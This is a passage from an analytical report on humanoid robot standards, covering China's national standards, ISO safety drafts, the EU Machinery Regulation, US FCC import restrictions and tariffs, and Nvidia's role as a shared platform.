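China may also be able to influence international standards for robot planning, where its drafters had no international standard to adopt, according to Zhuo. If China offered the planning part of its national series to ISO as a first draft, other countries would have to argue for changes to a finished document, which is harder than helping to write one from the start. China does not seem to have done so yet.

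### Safety work is less advanced

Safety standards matter more for access to foreign markets than tests of how well a robot walks. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or can stand without active control, according to a report by the engineers' association IEEE (2025). Cutting the power is often the safest response to danger with an ordinary robot arm, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby.

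If a robot of height L toppled from upright like a rigid pole, its top would hit the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres a second. This is only a rough guide, because a real robot bends and may catch itself, but it is fourteen times the 0.5 metres a second that the Chinese national standards advise near people. Limiting a robot's walking speed does not reduce the speed of such a fall.

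ISO has at least two safety projects that would cover humanoids.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Committee draft, by June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Safety requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft, January 2026 |

ISO limits the first to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so shops, parks and homes are outside its scope. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, which would exclude some remotely operated humanoids. A second part will deal with fitting the robot into a particular workplace. ISO's outline of the common standard covers industrial sites and places open to people of any age or ability, but that project was at an earlier stage.

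ISO's Working Group 12 is drafting the balance standard. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, describes multi-day meetings where manufacturers, safety engineers and other specialists debate the wording. The work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. By then, Chinese makers will have sold many thousands more robots. They have a strong reason to take part, because a rule that required an expensive redesign would cost them the most.

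### What the European Union requires

From 20 January 2027, the main law for a humanoid sold in the EU will be the Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023 to replace an older directive. The manufacturer has to:

- assess the risks of the robot and design it to meet the law's health and safety requirements
- prepare technical documents and instructions
- sign a declaration that the robot complies
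- put the CE mark on it

For many machines, the manufacturer can do all of this itself. But if a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. A humanoid that uses such a system to decide when to stop for a person could need this assessment. Its maker might avoid the assessment by giving that job to a separate, conventional safety system. Other EU laws cover the robot's radio, its cybersecurity and the personal data its cameras record.

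European standards make it easier to show that a machine complies with the regulation. Once the European Commission has listed a standard as supporting the regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A Chinese GB/T standard does not give a manufacturer this presumption. The manufacturer could still include its test results in the technical documents, but would have to explain how the results show that the machine meets each European requirement. The Chinese standards published so far would help little because they contain so little on safety.

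An ISO standard has a much better route into Europe than a Chinese national standard. CEN, the European standards body, adopted ISO's 2025 safety standard for industrial robots as *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), and its members must adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a similar adoption project for the balance standard, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which began in January 2026. If Chinese delegates win an argument over the ISO text, their wording could become part of a national standard in Germany, France and the other member countries. That would give China far more influence than asking each country to recognise Chinese standards.

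If ISO keeps to its timetable, it will publish the balance standard about eighteen months after the new EU law starts to apply. During those months, makers will have to argue more of their safety case from first principles. European and Chinese companies face the same problem, though large companies can more easily pay for the specialists.

Europe may also begin to favour local production. Zhang cites a South China Morning Post report on a leaked draft of the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act, which would add robotics to the strategic sectors covered by "made in Europe" policies. Such a preference could reduce Chinese makers' sales even if their robots met every safety rule.

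### The United States judges where the robot was built

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that emit radio signals, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses a security risk. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), new models of these robots can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

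The rule covers more than humanoids. *United States* (2026), a notice by the Chinese state institute CAICT, includes four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots in its summary of the definition. The rule also applies to robots from every foreign country, including Japan and Germany, although the Associated Press described China as its main target.

Americans can keep the robots they own, and companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, so headlines calling the measure a ban on foreign humanoids overstate its immediate effect. But Chinese makers replace their models quickly, so fewer of their current products will be eligible each year. Charlene Chen (2026), in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, reported that Chinese companies were assessing the effect on future products.

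No Chinese test result addresses the FCC's objection. Its July notice quotes security officials who fear that foreign intelligence services could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or that attackers could take control of the machines. The officials also object to any dependence on foreign supply, and that objection would remain even if a robot passed a perfect security test.

Manufacturers can ask the Department of War for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an applicant must commit to a plan to move production to the United States. Approval seems unlikely for Unitree, which the Pentagon recently put on a list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Changes to older models are also difficult. In October the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a robot it had authorised before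 the new rule.

The rule could also affect American companies. According to LexBlog (2026), a robot is "foreign-produced" if it does not qualify as a domestic product under US government purchasing rules, which include a domestic-content test. Tesla builds Optimus in California but probably relies heavily on Chinese parts. If too much of the robot's value comes from abroad, a new version might count as foreign despite being built in the US. Cheaper Chinese joints would then be much less useful to Tesla, even if they met a common standard.

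Congress has worked on its own restrictions. The GUARD Act would have security agencies review humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries, and could lead the FCC to list them, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters fear a repeat of the drone market, which China came to dominate. The FCC has since listed robots from all countries, but its rule doesn't affect federal government purchases. Richard Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a separate bill in July to stop the military from using Chinese robots.

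The United States may impose tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. The White House published *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) on 28 October, after the Commerce Department found that such imports threaten national security. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reported that the president had ordered talks and that tariffs could follow after 180 days. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines* (Sun, 2026) gives the end of that period as 26 April 2027.

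Tariffs on machinery could also make American robots more expensive. Sun found that the United States imports about half of its machine tools, and she could not confirm that any American company builds small gear grinders in volume. A robot maker that wants to replace Chinese gears with American ones may have to import the machines that cut them.

The American market is therefore almost closed to new Chinese humanoids for now. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the restriction removes an important future market but won't materially slow China's development of humanoids, because Chinese makers have a large manufacturing base at home and can export to other countries. This seems right in the short term, given how many of the robots stay in China.

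### Mutual recognition

Yicai reported that the August draft guideline includes plans to follow important international standards, encourage Chinese organisations to help write them, and promote mutual recognition between Chinese and foreign standards. Mutual recognition can mean that two governments accept each other's requirements as equivalent, or that each keeps its own requirements but accepts tests by the other's laboratories.

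Accepting test results would be easier, because neither side would have to change its law, and it could still save money. If a European test cost 500,000 yuan, the illustrative figure used earlier for testing one model, a company that sold 50 robots in Europe would have to add 10,000 yuan to the price of each to recover the cost. If Europe accepted Chinese laboratories' results, a Chinese laboratory could run the European test while the robot was being developed, and the company would avoid a second round of testing.

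No agreement of either kind seems to cover humanoids yet. An agreement on requirements is unlikely soon, because the two sides have little to compare until both have humanoid safety standards. The ISO walking tests are a more realistic start, since laboratories in both markets can use the same method, and a buyer might accept the results even without an agreement. An agreement on safety tests would not help in the United States as long as the FCC rule depends on where a product is made.

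### Nvidia's platform is already a common standard

Chinese humanoid makers already share a platform owned by an American company, Nvidia. According to MERICS, most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's products in some way. Its Jetson modules are small computers that run AI models inside a robot, and its Isaac software lets developers build a virtual robot and train it in simulation. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, ENGINEAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive Thor, the latest version of Jetson.

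Nvidia offered tools that worked well together, and developers built on them without a standards body having to approve the arrangement. Unitree trains its robots' movements in Isaac Lab, and Galbot used Isaac Sim to create a large dataset of robotic hands grasping objects. A company that leaves Nvidia's platform may have to convert its virtual robots, rewrite software and check that its trained models still behave safely on another chip. Each new project on the platform adds to that work.

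The Chinese standards and Nvidia's platform mostly cover different things. A standard wrist connector, for example, works the same whichever computer the robot uses. The two overlap more in data and simulation, where developers will probably choose whichever tools save them the most time. If the standards let developers move recordings and test scenes from one program to another, they would make it easier to leave Nvidia. But if Chinese engineers run the standard tests in Nvidia's Isaac software, the standards could strengthen Nvidia's position.

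For China, the greater risk is that Washington restricts the chips. MERICS explains that US export controls have not focused on Jetson modules because they are poorly suited to training large models in data centres. They have relatively little memory bandwidth, which limits how fast data reaches the processor, and they can't be linked to other chips. The focus of the controls could change as the modules become more powerful. A Chinese standard that kept robot software independent of any one chip would help if that happened, but companies would still need a good alternative chip.

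The American restrictions also create a problem for Nvidia, whose reference humanoid combines an American computer with a Chinese body. Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su told the Associated Press that the FCC rule could affect such partnerships. A developer can copy the design in a laboratory, but a company that wants to sell a new robot based on it in the United States will probably need a different body.

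### Foreign companies in China

A large home market can spread its standards abroad because foreign companies that want to sell there design products to meet them. More than three quarters of the world's humanoid shipments go to customers in China, so a foreign maker would have good reason to adopt a connector or test that Chinese buyers wanted. This incentive currently affects little foreign business. By IDC's count, non-Chinese companies made at most about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and they probably sold most of them outside China.

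Foreign companies have no seat on the MIIT committee, so they have less access to the drafting than their Chinese rivals. The committee and the electronics standards institute CESI plan to work with companies and researchers "both in China and internationally", according to SESEC. Tesla helped revise the car-charging standards, which shows that a foreign company can do detailed technical work in China. But Tesla could offer the practical knowledge of its factory engineers, whereas a small European maker of robot hands may struggle even to follow drafts in Chinese.

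The humanoid standards are voluntary, so the tests a foreign company must do would depend on what its customers, many of them state-owned, require in their contracts. Those customers could start requiring CR certification. The scheme already uses measurements from the ISO standard, so a foreign maker might be able to prepare for it at home.

Registration under the lifecycle specification could be more troublesome. The identity code includes the country, so the system seems able to cover foreign robots. A foreign maker might worry about giving a Chinese platform details of its parts and repairs, especially if its competitors help run the scheme.

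Data rules could affect how fast a foreign robot improves. Chinese law requires a government security assessment before companies send "important data" abroad, and a humanoid's cameras may record a factory's layout and products all day. A foreign maker might have to keep those recordings in China and train a separate model there. Tesla's plan to learn from thousands of identical robots would work less well if it had to split their data by country. Chinese makers face a similar problem in the United States, where officials cite the robots' data as one reason for blocking them.

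### Shared groundwork or industrial rivalry?

Some people involved present the standards as common groundwork. Qiao says that differing national requirements create invisible trade barriers, and that a shared ISO method could benefit an American or German laboratory as much as a Chinese one. Zhang sees ISO's safety work as a basis for convergence. She argues that the world does not have to split into two robot industries, because companies still depend on each other's parts. Governments could protect the most sensitive uses and still agree on basic safety, incident reports and connections for low-risk industrial work.

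Yicai's August editorial openly argues that China should use its lead in shipments to gain more power over standards. It also presents China's definition of a humanoid as an important contribution to the international system. A fair walking test helps every buyer, but it also gives a small advantage to the country that wrote it, because that country's companies have practised the test and may own patents on the equipment.

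Rivalry between the United States and China has so far divided the market more than the standards have. Concerns about data, cyberattacks and supply chains led the United States to block new foreign robots three months before China published its first national humanoid standards. Abandoning the Chinese standards would not remove those concerns. Zhang expects many companies to design for two sets of rules, which would be expensive for small ones. If a separate export version cost 5 million yuan to design and test, it would add 1,250 yuan per robot when spread over 4,000 robots, but 100,000 yuan per robot when spread over 50.

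The national test methods that Chinese drafters are now writing will give better evidence of China's intentions. The ISO walking tests are an obvious starting point for motion control. If the drafters adopt the ISO method, a foreign maker could use the same results in China and Germany. If they write a different one without a good technical reason, foreign companies would have to pay for a second set of tests, and the standards would look much more like a tool of rivalry.
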